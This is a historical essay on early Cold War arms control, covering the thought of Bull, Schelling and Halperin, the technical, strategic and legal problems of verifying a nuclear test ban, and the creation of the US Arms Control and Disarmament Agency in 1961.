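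Another possibility was an aggressive government that doubted its opponent's will to fight. Jervis contrasts 1914, when threats may have made both sides less secure, with the late 1930s, when British conciliation failed to prevent war. If both sides have missiles that can survive an attack, the kind of danger seen in 1914 is reduced, but such missiles do less to stop an aggressor and may even encourage one. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, and its threat to start a nuclear war over Berlin was less believable if Soviet missiles were sure to survive and hit American cities. Jervis answers that a small war could still get out of hand, and that this risk alone gives an aggressor reason to be careful.

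### Hedley Bull and the politics of arms races

Bull came to the subject in 1956, when the disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker hired him to help with his research. O'Neill (2008), in *Remembering Hedley*, reports that Bull began by reading the records of the 1930s disarmament conferences to judge whether they had brought governments closer to an agreement. He found that the differences between governments had stayed wide and had grown as tension rose in East Asia and Central Europe. He and Noel-Baker stopped working together in 1957.

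Bull then spent nearly a year in the United States on a fellowship that his head of department had arranged, largely to keep him out of the British army. When he came back, people regarded him as the London academic who knew most about the American debate. In 1959 he published a long, critical review of Noel-Baker's book *The Arms Race*. He argued that wars come from political tensions, not simply from the accumulation of weapons. He also feared that a world authority strong enough to enforce disarmament would be oppressive, and preferred several centres of power even if they sometimes went to war.

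The Institute for Strategic Studies, founded in London in 1958, chose Bull to write up the work of a study group on arms control. The group met every few weeks to discuss a paper by him, and these papers grew into his book *The control of the arms race* (Bull, 1961). According to *Hedley Bull* (Krepon, 2012), the group included Schelling, Wohlstetter and Noel-Baker. Bull's agreement with the Americans is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if he had reached his conclusions alone. But he had found his main evidence, the conference records of the 1930s, before he went to the United States.

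Bull defined arms control as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy", which could apply to the number, type, location or use of weapons. This is close to Schelling and Halperin's definition but somewhat narrower. For example, a direct line between Washington and Moscow, which Schelling had been considering, could prevent a false alarm from starting a war. It is cooperation between potential enemies, but it does not obviously restrain anyone's armaments.

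The books differ more on politics. Bull wrote that arms races generally begin with political conflicts, continue because of them and fade when the conflicts fade. He argued that arms control could start and last only under certain political conditions, and that "no technical means" could exclude politics from it. He accepted that some weapons, or ways of deploying them, make a decision to go to war more likely, but he did not think an agreement could settle what governments would later want.

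The dispute over Berlin, which the Soviet Union had been pressing the Western powers to leave since late 1958, illustrates the difference. If Schelling and Halperin were right, the United States and the Soviet Union could make themselves safer by protecting their missiles even if they never agreed about the city. If Bull was right, a worsening dispute over Berlin could prevent an agreement about missiles or break an existing one. Both arguments can be true. A country can protect its own missiles without anyone's permission, so that part of the American programme did not need better relations. Limits on numbers did, and Robert Lovett had warned in January 1959 that talks about force limits would turn into talks about Germany.

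Jervis gave Bull's side further support, writing after Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had begun to change the Soviet Union. He thought the unprecedented progress in arms control at that time owed more to change inside the country than to new technology or clever ideas.

Bull also had doubts about making war less violent. In his 1959 review he had argued that nuclear weapons prevented war because they were so frightful, and that making war less frightful would make it more likely. He therefore opposed both small battlefield nuclear weapons and missile defences. Schelling and Halperin counted making war less violent among the aims of arms control. They could answer that deterrence might fail by accident, and that the frightfulness of the weapons would then have no benefit.

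Bull hoped for some disarmament, but expected it to be limited and to last only where both sides gained from it. The historian Michael Howard, whom O'Neill quotes, watched Bull present his argument at the Institute's conference in Oxford in 1960. Howard summed it up as the view that the best anyone could do for mistrustful governments was help them to "distrust one another a little less".

### David Frisch's volume

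Frisch, a physicist at MIT, edited the other book from the summer study, *Arms Reduction: Program and Issues*. As the title suggests, it focused on cuts in weapons, whereas Schelling and Halperin treated cuts as one of many possible measures. A 2011 reprint lists Feld, Bothwell and Sohn among the contributors. Feld had written on inspection techniques for Daedalus, and inspection matters more when a treaty requires cuts than when each country only protects its own missiles.

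Sohn's presence also shows the wide range of political views at the study. In 1958 he and the lawyer Grenville Clark had published a detailed plan for complete disarmament under a much stronger United Nations. Bull thought such a central authority would be dangerous. Schelling and Halperin's approach did not need one, since each government would keep its weapons and act in its own interest.

The same meetings produced one book about making deterrence safer and another about reducing arms, and someone who had helped write the best-known plan for world disarmament contributed to the second. This supports Wilson's view that early arms control had no unified doctrine. *Strategy and Arms Control* later became the standard statement of what the group believed, but in 1960 some members of the group wanted to go considerably further.

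### The book reaches the Kennedy administration

Kennedy took office on 20 January 1961. In a 2005 interview with Atkinson, Schelling recalled that officials in the new administration had the book within two weeks. He was speaking more than forty years later, but his memory closely fits an archival record that lists a version of Schelling and Halperin's text dated 5 February, sixteen days after the inauguration. Gavin also says the book reached officials within weeks, but he relies on Atkinson, so this adds no further support.

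Atkinson concluded that one can rarely trace the influence of academic research on an administration "so clearly and directly". But the story shows how the book reached its readers, not how much it influenced them. Schelling and Halperin knew the right people and finished at the right time, which few academic authors manage. Several of those readers had already discussed the chapters in the autumn, so they knew the ideas before the book arrived, and their comments may have shaped it.

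Rowen's case shows how hard it is to establish that Schelling and Halperin's book influenced policy. He had written about secure deterrent forces with Wohlstetter in 1959, the year before the summer study. If he argued at the Defense Department for better-protected missiles, he could have done so without reading it. Better evidence of influence would be a decision that officials changed because of the book, or a memorandum that used its argument. Similar evidence exists for a paper Schelling wrote in July 1961 on how to use nuclear weapons to put pressure on the Soviet Union over Berlin. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Bundy noted that the paper had made a "deep impression" on the president.

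## Inspection: how the disciplines divided one problem

Inspection means using instruments or visits to gather evidence about whether a party is keeping an agreement. Verification also includes interpreting that evidence and judging whether the party has complied. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on nuclear tests, physicists and seismologists estimated what instruments could detect, strategists asked how much undetected cheating would matter, and lawyers asked who should decide whether a country had cheated. But each group had to make assumptions about the others' questions, and some of the worst disputes began with those assumptions.

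### The Geneva experts' network

Tests in the air are fairly easy to detect because they spread radioactive debris. In September 1957, however, the United States set off a 1.7-kiloton bomb (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT) under the Nevada desert and kept all the debris below ground. To detect such a test from a distance, other countries had to rely on seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. Lay told the National Security Council in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* that the existing American system could detect an underground explosion of 10 kilotons but could not identify it as nuclear.

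Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to design something better. They had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the Nevada test, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical problems of a comprehensive test ban treaty.

The experts accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station first moves up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground at some stations first moves down. Seismologists therefore had to see the first movement clearly at several stations, which meant placing stations closer together to identify small explosions.

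The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations. The American physicists Harold Brown and Richard Latter calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of ten ships and 160 to 170 land stations, each with about ten seismometers. This network would identify about 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. The experts recommended a system based on his plan, with stations from 1,000 to more than 3,500 kilometres apart, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*, a newspaper article from that August.

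Even with this network, between 20 earthquakes a year (the Soviet estimate) and 100 (the American one) might be mistaken for explosions of about five kilotons. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, pointed out that one side or the other would have to suspect a violation two to eight times a month. The Western experts wanted inspectors to visit the site of every unidentified event. The Soviet experts wanted an international commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member. The physicists and seismologists had no way to settle that question and left it to the diplomats.

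### New data and Latter's cavity

Results from further American underground tests in October 1958 weakened the experts' conclusions within months. The explosions appeared to produce weaker signals than expected, so they could be confused with smaller earthquakes, which are far more common than large ones. American officials now thought the Geneva network would identify 90 per cent of events only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

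Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND and Richard's brother, then showed how a country could hide a test. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the surrounding rock and sends out a strong seismic wave. If the bomb explodes in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and the wave is much weaker. The 300-fold reduction that Teller cited in Daedalus came from Albert Latter's calculations.

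Small experiments with chemical explosives supported the theory, though the reduction they showed was less than 300-fold. A panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner thought a tenfold reduction was more likely in practice. Digging the cavity was also hard. The United States planned one for an explosion of only 0.1 kilotons and expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 the project had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity, even though its engineers did not have to work in secret.

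The Berkner panel recommended 100 seismometers at each station instead of ten. It also proposed unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions, which could identify 98 per cent of one-kiloton events. The panel's call for more research had a large effect on seismology. Before 1960 basic research in the field received about $0.7 million a year in national support. By 1962 Project Vela, the Defense Department's programme on detecting nuclear tests, had received $60 million in a single year, making it the largest American research investment in arms control, according to Finkelstein's *Arms inspection* (1962).

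### Twenty inspections among a hundred events

In February 1960 the United States stopped insisting on a visit to every suspicious event. It proposed banning underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, then thought to correspond to about 20 kilotons, with an annual quota of inspections. The quota would cover 30 per cent of unidentified events, or about 20 visits a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government later offered three visits a year.

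Suppose there are N suspicious events in a year, of which v are secret tests, and inspectors visit n of them at random. If they always recognise a test when they visit its site, the chance that they find at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − v, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways of choosing n events from N. With 20 inspections, 100 events and one secret test, P is 20 per cent. With five secret tests, the chance that all of them escape is (80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96), or about 32 per cent, so P is 68 per cent.

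| Suspicious events | Inspections | Chance of finding a single secret test | Chance of finding at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 68% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 42% |
| 100 | 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 15 | 3 | 20% | 74% |

A quota thus works much better against a series of tests than against a single test, and a government usually needs a series to develop a new weapon.

The number of suspicious events matters as much as the number of inspections. By August 1962, Project Vela had reduced the estimate for the Soviet Union to between 10 and 15 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75. Three inspections among 15 events have the same chance of finding a single test as 20 inspections among 100 events. On this evidence, the Soviet offer was better than it had looked in 1961. But by then the United States was proposing to ban underground tests of every size, and smaller events would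 have added to the number of suspicious events.

Inspectors could improve on these odds by choosing the most suspicious events, but they could also do worse if they searched in the wrong place. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton bomb in a salt formation in New Mexico. Seismologists' estimate of its position was so far off that the bomb would have been outside the 200 square kilometres that a Soviet proposal allowed inspectors to search. They also estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres instead of about 350 metres, an error that would have led them to classify it as an earthquake.

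### Feld on hidden weapons

A bomb in a warehouse is harder to detect than a nuclear test because it doesn't shake the ground. Bernard Feld's essay in Daedalus addressed this problem and divided inspection into three kinds: physical inspection with instruments and visits, inspection of records, and what he called "nonphysical" inspection, which relied on people.

To estimate how many bombs a country might have hidden, Feld proposed comparing several kinds of evidence about past production. A reactor's heat output indicates how much plutonium it has made. Mining records show how much uranium went in, and chemical analysis of the waste gives a further check. But the possible error grows with the total produced, so every year without an agreement made this part of inspection harder. A 5 per cent error on one tonne of plutonium leaves 50 kilograms unaccounted for, enough for about eight bombs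 like the one dropped on Nagasaki, and the same percentage error on ten tonnes leaves enough for about eighty.

Feld was a physicist, but his hardest cases, which instruments and records could not detect, depended on psychology and law. He suggested that inspectors might ask the public to report violations, question officials who were likely to know about them, or keep a census of scientists and notice when many disappeared from ordinary work. He saw that the census would miss anyone who went straight from university to a secret laboratory. He also listed lie detectors, drugs and hypnosis as subjects for research, and reminded readers of constitutional limits.

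Feld discussed a 1958 study edited by the industrial engineer Seymour Melman, who argued that many imperfect methods together could make evasion very risky. Four methods that each had a 30 per cent chance of finding a violation would together have a 76 per cent chance if they were independent. They may not be, because a police state that is good at hiding factories may also be good at silencing witnesses. Melman's conclusion relied on successful "inspection by the people", and Feld noted that one could question the conclusion because American and Soviet society differed.

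Feld also warned that a more elaborate system would create more opportunities for friction. He called the 1946 American plan for international ownership of nuclear plants a perfect "technical" solution that was useless because its designers had neglected politics.

### What chance of discovery is enough?

No seismologist could say whether a 20 per cent chance of discovery was enough, because that depends on what a country would gain by cheating and what it would lose if caught. Let G be the gain from a secret test that nobody discovers, L the loss from being caught, both compared with keeping the treaty, and p the chance of discovery. A government that weighs these will expect to lose by cheating if

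p × L > (1 − p) × G

At a 20 per cent chance of discovery, the loss must be more than four times the gain. At 3 per cent it must be more than 32 times, while at 68 per cent a loss of half the gain is enough.

The size of G was mainly a question for strategists. Schelling and Halperin considered a violation most serious if it gave someone a reason to strike first. Hidden missiles are more likely to give such a reason when declared forces are small, so a treaty that makes deep cuts needs better inspection than one that leaves large forces in place.

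Halperin and Brennan distinguished three possible aims of an inspection system: to detect every violation, to deter violations, or to guarantee security. Suppose the Soviet Union secretly tests a two-kiloton bomb and nobody notices. A system meant to detect every violation has failed. One meant to deter violations has also failed in this case, though it may have prevented other tests. But a system meant to guarantee the security of the United States has still succeeded if the bomb doesn't change the military balance.

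Finkelstein, a vice-president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who had helped with the Daedalus issue, compared inspection to a net, which could have a large mesh that catches only violations that could upset the strategic balance, or a fine one that catches nearly everything. He thought progress might depend on whether governments were willing to accept the large mesh. He also pointed out that a government that keeps an agreement has an interest in proving it, so inspectors need not do all the work. After a suspicious earthquake, for example, the government could invite inspectors in even if they had used up their quota of inspections.

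Two panels answered the strategists' question differently for the test ban. In April 1958, a panel under Hans Bethe, a physicist who advised Eisenhower, concluded that a ban carried little risk for the United States, because continued testing would help the Soviet Union catch up. In 1962, a panel under Paul Nitze of the Defense Department estimated that the detection system in the American draft treaty could miss explosions of up to 1.5 to 3 kilotons in the volcanic rock of Nevada, and up to 10 to 20 kilotons in loose soil. The Nitze panel thought tests below those limits would still let the Soviet Union study most of the important principles of weapon design.

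### Sohn's courts

The lawyers' part of the problem began when a government disputed the evidence or refused to admit inspectors. In his Daedalus essay, Louis Sohn imagined the manager of a nuclear power plant obstructing an inspection. The government might then say that the treaty does not cover the plant, that the inspectors have used up their annual quota, or that they applied through the wrong channels. In another example, inspectors find what they believe is a military unit, and the government insists it is a training camp for athletes.

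Sohn thought a treaty would be worthless if each country could decide for itself what it had promised. But the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept the International Court of Justice, where only two of the 15 judges came from Communist countries. One of his alternatives was eight regional courts, each with three judges from outside the region. An appeal court would have three Western, three Communist and three neutral judges. If East and West disagreed, the neutral judges would decide, so both superpowers would have to trust them with matters of national security.

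The courts would also protect the countries under inspection. An international disarmament organisation that wanted to exceed its inspection quota would have to show a court reasonable cause for suspicion, much as police do to get a search warrant. Scientific evidence too weak to prove a violation, such as an inconclusive seismogram, might still justify a visit.

Sohn had seen how new data upset the test-ban talks, and he wanted a way to revise technical rules without a new treaty each time. He adapted a procedure from the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union. The court would check that an amendment fitted the treaty's purpose, and the member states could then adopt it by a two-thirds majority that included most of the principal powers. If they rejected the amendment, a country could ask the court to release it from any obligation that inspectors could no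 longer check properly.

Penalties were the weakest part of the scheme. Sohn wanted them to grow with the offence, and he wanted governments to have a chance to punish companies or officials who had broken the treaty without orders. He thought economic sanctions would usually work against small countries. Against a superpower he could offer little except the threat to cancel the treaty, and the other countries would have to prove their case in court before withdrawing. A government that believed its rival was secretly rearming would be unlikely to wait for a ruling, so Sohn allowed countries to take emergency steps while the court was deciding.

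### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé of RAND thought the debate had concentrated too much on detection. His 1960 study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* argued that a government will risk detection unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He developed the argument in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961.

Iklé expected little from world opinion, partly because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions might restrain a cautious government more than an adventurous one, and would be hard to keep up. The injured country might not want to endanger its other policies over a violation that had already happened. Democracies would also need evidence that the public accepted as impartial.

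Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains how Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response to a treaty violation. "Restorative" measures, such as resuming its own tests, return the injured country to the position it would have had without the treaty. "Punitive" measures go further and leave the violator worse off than if it had complied.

Restoration alone is a poor deterrent. If the violator is no worse off after being caught than if it had complied, L in the formula is zero, and even a 99 per cent chance of discovery does not deter. Iklé summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To make L larger, the injured country must be willing to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. Because this would hurt the injured country too, the violator has reason to doubt the threat.

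Events soon illustrated part of his argument. When the Soviet Union openly resumed testing on 1 September 1961, detection was no problem, but the United States was poorly prepared to respond. Its weapons laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable for tests, in case the purchase looked like preparation to end the moratorium. The Americans managed a small underground test two weeks later but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

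The Joint Chiefs of Staff remembered this in 1963. In return for supporting a treaty against atmospheric tests, they wanted the country to stay ready to resume such tests promptly, which was a restorative measure in Iklé's sense. They also asked for stronger laboratories, better detection and an extensive programme of underground tests. Kennedy agreed, but Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought these concessions had seriously harmed the cause of disarmament.

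### Inspection by zones

Sohn also proposed a way to reduce the inspection a treaty would need at the start. He explained it to a student group at Harvard in March 1961, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sohn Discusses Arms Control*. Each country would divide its territory into ten zones and spread its weapons equally among them. The other country would then choose one zone, where inspectors would supervise complete disarmament. Over time, inspectors could move on to the other zones.

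The plan works like sharing a cake between two children, where one cuts and the other chooses. A country that does not know which zone its rival will choose has no safe place to hide weapons. Suppose it hides some in three of the ten zones, the rival chooses zones at random, and inspectors search each one thoroughly. The chance that they find hidden weapons is 30 per cent after one zone, 53 per cent after two and 71 per cent after three. If the country hides weapons in all ten zones, inspectors will find some in the first. If it hides them all in one zone, the chance of discovery rises by only 10 percentage points with each zone searched, but a single search could expose all of them.

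The rival could also base its choice on its own intelligence without having to explain the choice or reveal a spy.

Zones also offered an answer to the Soviet complaint about "control without disarmament", which had helped wreck the surprise attack conference in 1958. If a country spread 100 missiles evenly across its zones, the first inspectors would see only ten of them, and the country would be giving those up anyway. The positions of the other 90 would stay secret, so inspection would not help an attacker find them.

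The plan relied on probability, but it also needed law to work. A treaty would have to define what made zones equal, since one might contain a capital city and another mostly forest. It would have to stop a country from moving weapons out of a zone once a rival had chosen that zone for inspection, and set a penalty if inspectors found something undeclared. The zones also did not cover missile submarines.

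The idea reached the disarmament conference in Geneva within about a year. On 20 March 1962 the British foreign secretary, Lord Home, told delegates that inspection by sampling held considerable promise, and a week later the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, offered detailed plans. The Soviet delegation had not responded to either by 11 April, according to Hansard (1962), the record of the British Parliament. The American disarmament plan of 18 April nevertheless included "progressive zonal inspection", as The Press' *New Arms Plan* (1962) reported.

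### The same data and opposite conclusions

For the division of labour to work, physicists and seismologists had to agree on what the network could detect, and others had to decide whether that was good enough. They came closest to this in 1958. When Soviet, American and British experts met again in Geneva in November 1959 to discuss the new data, they could not even agree on the size of the explosions' signals.

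Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how the dispute followed national lines. The American scientists used the readings from every station. The Soviet scientists left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where the structure of the earth weakens seismic waves, and two stations in California with unusually low readings. The two delegations then fitted different formulas for the magnitude M of an explosion of Y kilotons:

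- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas nearly agree at 20 kilotons, giving 4.95 and 5.07, but at one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. The American scientists concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as large as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists put the number at 3,000. Checking a ban on small tests looked almost impossible with the American figure but manageable with the Soviet one.

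Barth found no evidence that either group was arguing in bad faith. The Americans had no instructions to stress disagreement, and the Soviet scientists may well have believed what they said. There were so few explosions to study that the data were consistent with both interpretations, and each scientist accepted the one that suited his government.

Neither formula proved right. Later measurements in Nevada put a one-kiloton explosion at about magnitude 3.9, halfway between the two predictions. At the site in Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union went on to test, the figure was about 4.45, so small explosions there were easier to detect than even the Soviet scientists had claimed. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists had found that almost no earthquakes in the Soviet Union or China looked like five-kiloton explosions. Romney had expected 100 to 500 a year. However,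 the Americans had been right in principle that explosions could be muffled in cavities, a theory the Soviet scientists had rejected.

The Americans disagreed about policy rather than physics. Bethe accepted the cavity theory and still favoured a test ban. Teller, who had suggested the research that led to the theory, thought it showed that a ban would be foolish. Latter also opposed a ban, but he and Bethe presented the theory to the Soviet delegation together.

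Bethe and Teller differed about what would happen without a treaty. Bethe's 1958 panel had judged that continued testing would erode the American lead and that a ban would bring large political advantages. Teller thought that the United States needed more tests and that the Soviet Union would cheat if it could. He compared inspectors to police chasing bootleggers, with the bootleggers at an advantage. Both men could have accepted the same chance of discovery and still disagreed about the treaty, because the formula only compares cheating with compliance and can't be used to decide whether a country should sign.

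These were political judgements, and physicists had no special authority to make them. Bethe's panel assessed the political effects of a ban although it had no political scientists or diplomats. Teller was right to complain that it had ignored deliberate evasion, but his confidence that the Soviet Union would cheat did not come from physics either.

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the two governments moved closer on the number of inspections. Kennedy asked for eight to ten a year, and Khrushchev offered two or three. A compromise on the number might not have been enough to secure a complete test ban. Goodby's *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* records that by April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any treaty that did not permit tests below a threshold. They would have objected to a complete ban even with perfect inspection. Finkelstein had similarly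 thought that both governments might be arguing about inspection because they were not ready to decide which weapons to control.

In July 1963 the American negotiators in Moscow made a last attempt at a complete test ban. They had brought one seismologist, Frank Press, and tried to arrange for him to meet Soviet seismologists, but their hosts said these were all out of town or unavailable. Ten days after the talks began, the American, British and Soviet governments initialled a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not ban underground tests or provide for inspection.

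## The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1961

The text the negotiators initialled in Moscow came from a draft that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) had written the year before. Congress created the agency in September 1961, after the United States had gone poorly prepared to a series of disarmament conferences. The President's Science Advisory Committee had asked for a permanent organisation of this kind in 1959.

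### Humphrey's proposal

In his Daedalus essay, Senator Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota, who chaired the Senate's disarmament subcommittee, blamed the poor preparation on how the government was organised. The State Department was responsible for policy but had no money or staff for research. The Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the CIA carried out technical studies with little coordination, and hardly anyone studied how an agreement would affect military strategy or foreign policy. When the State Department proposed that both sides reduce their armed forces, the Pentagon would announce that it was cutting American forces anyway, which left the negotiators with nothing to trade.

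Temporary study groups had not helped. In 1959 the secretary of state asked Charles Coolidge, a Boston lawyer, to review disarmament policy. The State Department found his report useless when it arrived in January 1960 and had to start again a few days before meeting with U.S. allies.

Humphrey's best example concerned nuclear tests. In April 1959 officials asked the AEC to study how a country could hide a test, and the Defense Department to study how to detect one. The AEC completed a series of experiments by the end of the year, but the Defense Department did not start until 1960 because two of its divisions spent months arguing over which should be in charge. Teller had noticed that concealment was advancing faster than detection, and thought this showed how hard a ban would be to enforce. Humphrey's account suggests that concealment was ahead partly because the AEC, which built the bombs,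 was keener to do its share of the research. He quoted James Fisk, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who thought the two departments should not have to carry "the burden both of maximizing and, simultaneously, minimizing arms".

The journalist Saville Davis described a related problem in the same issue. The Defense Department and the AEC insisted on being consulted whenever the State Department wanted to take a substantial step. Washington therefore agreed only on the next step, and its negotiators never knew how far they could eventually go.

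Eisenhower had already tried putting one person in charge. From 1955 to early 1958 Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, was his special assistant for disarmament, with a seat in the cabinet. But Stassen was also the chief negotiator, and while he was in London nobody of equal rank could speak for him in Washington. In May 1957 he gave the Soviet delegation a memorandum that his own government had not cleared, and Dulles rebuked him with the president's approval. Stassen also withheld his study groups' findings from Congress, citing executive privilege, the president's right to keep advice confidential.

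In February 1960 Humphrey introduced a bill for a National Peace Agency within the Executive Office of the President. It would plan and do research, while the State Department went on negotiating. He wanted research on military and political effects, on the technical side of inspection, and on how industries and regions that depended on military spending would adjust. He thought it vital that researchers in each area take account of results in the others.

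Humphrey had tried four times in 1959 to get money for such studies and failed each time. One attempt, an amendment printed in August with sponsors from both parties, would have paid for outside research on disarmament and ways of enforcing it (U.S. Senate, 1959). The Eisenhower administration gave Humphrey's efforts almost no support.

### The Disarmament Administration

Eisenhower had asked for a study of the problem in late 1959. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Kistiakowsky, by then the president's science adviser, wanted an office close to the White House that would leave negotiation to the diplomats. His proposal was much like Humphrey's. Christian Herter, who had succeeded Dulles as secretary of state, wanted the office in his own department, and the Defense Department supported him. Herter won, and on 9 September 1960 the State Department announced the US Disarmament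 Administration.

The presidential election was two months away, and the Democrats were complaining that Eisenhower had done too little for peace. Kennedy had proposed an arms control research institute that March. *New Disarmament Organization in Department of State* (1960), an Eisenhower Library briefing paper prepared for an August press conference, warned the president that Humphrey was taking an interest. In an oral history published by ADST, which interviews retired diplomats, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a Soviet specialist at the State Department, recalled that Eisenhower wanted to answer the Democrats' criticism and help Richard Nixon's campaign. The new office had perhaps 40 or 50 people, including Sonnenfeldt, who had resisted the transfer because he thought disarmament talks produced little but words.

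### From McCloy's draft to the Act

After the election Kennedy made John McCloy his disarmament adviser. McCloy, a Republican who had been the American high commissioner in postwar Germany, spent five months studying what kind of organisation the government needed, and a lawyer, George Bunn, drafted the bill under his direction. On 29 June 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for a "United States Disarmament Agency for World Peace and Security" in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1961). He wanted to expand the existing effort considerably in size, range of skills and authority.

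McCloy told the Senate, in effect, that the subject was too important to be "buried in the State Department". Thomas Graham, a former ACDA official, explained the reasoning in Senate testimony, *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process* (Graham, 2008). The State Department's main job is to maintain good relations with other countries, and arms control often requires pressing or criticising them. When these aims conflict within the department, the officials responsible for relations with the country usually win. Humphrey had seen this in the 1950s, when the department's disarmament office was interested in zones in Europe to guard against surprise attack, but its European bureau opposed them because they might make it harder to reunify Germany.

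Dean Rusk, the new secretary of state, supported the bill, unlike Herter, who had defended the department's territory. Rusk testified that disarmament raised technical, scientific and military problems that the department was not designed to handle. The Senate's version would have placed an independent agency within the State Department, but the House's version, which made it a separate body, prevailed. Muskie (1961) argued for the agency in *Creation of U.S. Agency for Arms Control and Disarmament*, telling his fellow senators that American departments had sometimes disagreed in the middle of negotiations and made the country look indecisive.

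Kennedy signed the bill in New York on 26 September 1961. In *Public Law 87-297* (U.S. Congress, 1961), Congress gave the agency four main functions:

- It would carry out, support and coordinate research for arms control policy.
- It would prepare for international negotiations and manage the American part in them.
- It would coordinate public information on the subject.
- It would prepare for the control systems that agreements might require, such as inspection, and where appropriate operate them.

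The research was to cover twelve subjects and any related problem the director chose. Physicists and engineers could lead the work on some, such as detecting nuclear tests, but most also needed other disciplines. Economists could estimate a country's military spending from its budget and industrial output, or study how American industry would adjust to disarmament. Lawyers and political scientists could design international control organisations. Another subject, which had interested Schelling, was how to reduce the danger of war through accident or miscalculation, including by improving communications between governments.

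The Act made the director the main adviser on arms control to both the president and the secretary of state. He had primary responsibility for the subject within the government, but under the direction of the secretary of state. Kennedy explained in his letter that the director could go straight to the president, but had to tell the secretary when he did so and what he had advised. Kennedy also intended him to attend every National Security Council meeting on disarmament. If the director disagreed with the Pentagon or the AEC on a major matter, the Act allowed the president to set up a procedure for hearing his case. A disagreement with the secretary of state was more awkward, since the director also worked for him.

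| | Humphrey's National Peace Agency (proposed) | Disarmament Administration | ACDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Executive Office of the President | Inside the State Department | Separate agency |
| Head reports to | President, and in some respects the secretary of state | Secretary of state | President and secretary of state |
| Negotiates? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Created by | Act of Congress | Executive decision | Act of Congress |

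Congress defined "arms control" and "disarmament" together, as measures to inspect, limit, reduce or eliminate weapons "under international agreement". This definition was much narrower than Schelling and Halperin's, because it left out restraint without an agreement.

### Lovett's beatniks

Robert Lovett, the former secretary of defense, warned Congress that the agency could become "a Mecca for a wide variety of screwballs" and get a reputation as "a sort of bureau of beatniks". Krepon's *ACDA* describes this as testimony against creating the agency, but the quoted words are about the people it might attract, and Lovett soon joined its advisory committee. Sonnenfeldt remembered a more basic objection from people in Congress who thought the whole business of disarmament was "kooky" and might lead the United States to disarm alone.

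The bill's sponsors and Congress responded to these fears in several ways. They put "arms control" ahead of "disarmament" in the agency's name, which Sonnenfeldt called a compromise. Every employee, consultant and contractor had to pass a full background investigation, at least as strict as any other government agency's. The president could appoint a General Advisory Committee of up to 15 people with the Senate's approval, and Kennedy made McCloy its chairman.

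Congress also provided that no action under the Act could oblige the United States to disarm, or to reduce or limit its forces, except through a treaty or a further act of Congress. A treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 34 senators could block one. A president could still choose to hold back a weapon, since that created no obligation. Koplow's *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments* also describes a clause that protected private gun ownership, but the 1961 text does not contain it, so Congress must have added it later.

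Kennedy chose William Foster as director. Foster was a Republican businessman who had led the American team at the 1958 surprise attack conference. He told Ruggieri (1971), in *The Man Who Made Arms Control 'Respectable'*, that he had assembled "a team of practical men who were surely anything but dreamers". But not everyone trusted the agency. In a Senate speech reproduced by FlaglerLive, Thomas Kuchel of California read out a letter from a Berkeley voter, who wrote that Kuchel either did not know what he had voted for in Public Law 87-297 or was a traitor.

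### Staff and money

ACDA took over the Disarmament Administration's staff, who became its negotiators. This gave the agency experienced diplomats, but Goodby, who worked on the test ban at ACDA, points out that the transfer also removed most of the ban's supporters from the State Department. Jacob Beam, a diplomat who specialised in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, headed the International Relations Bureau. Franklin Long headed the Science and Technology Bureau, which recruited the kind of scientists the State Department lacked. Bunn became general counsel, and the Pentagon placed military officers in key posts. The agency could also hire outside experts for up to 100 days a year, which suited professors who did not want to leave their universities.

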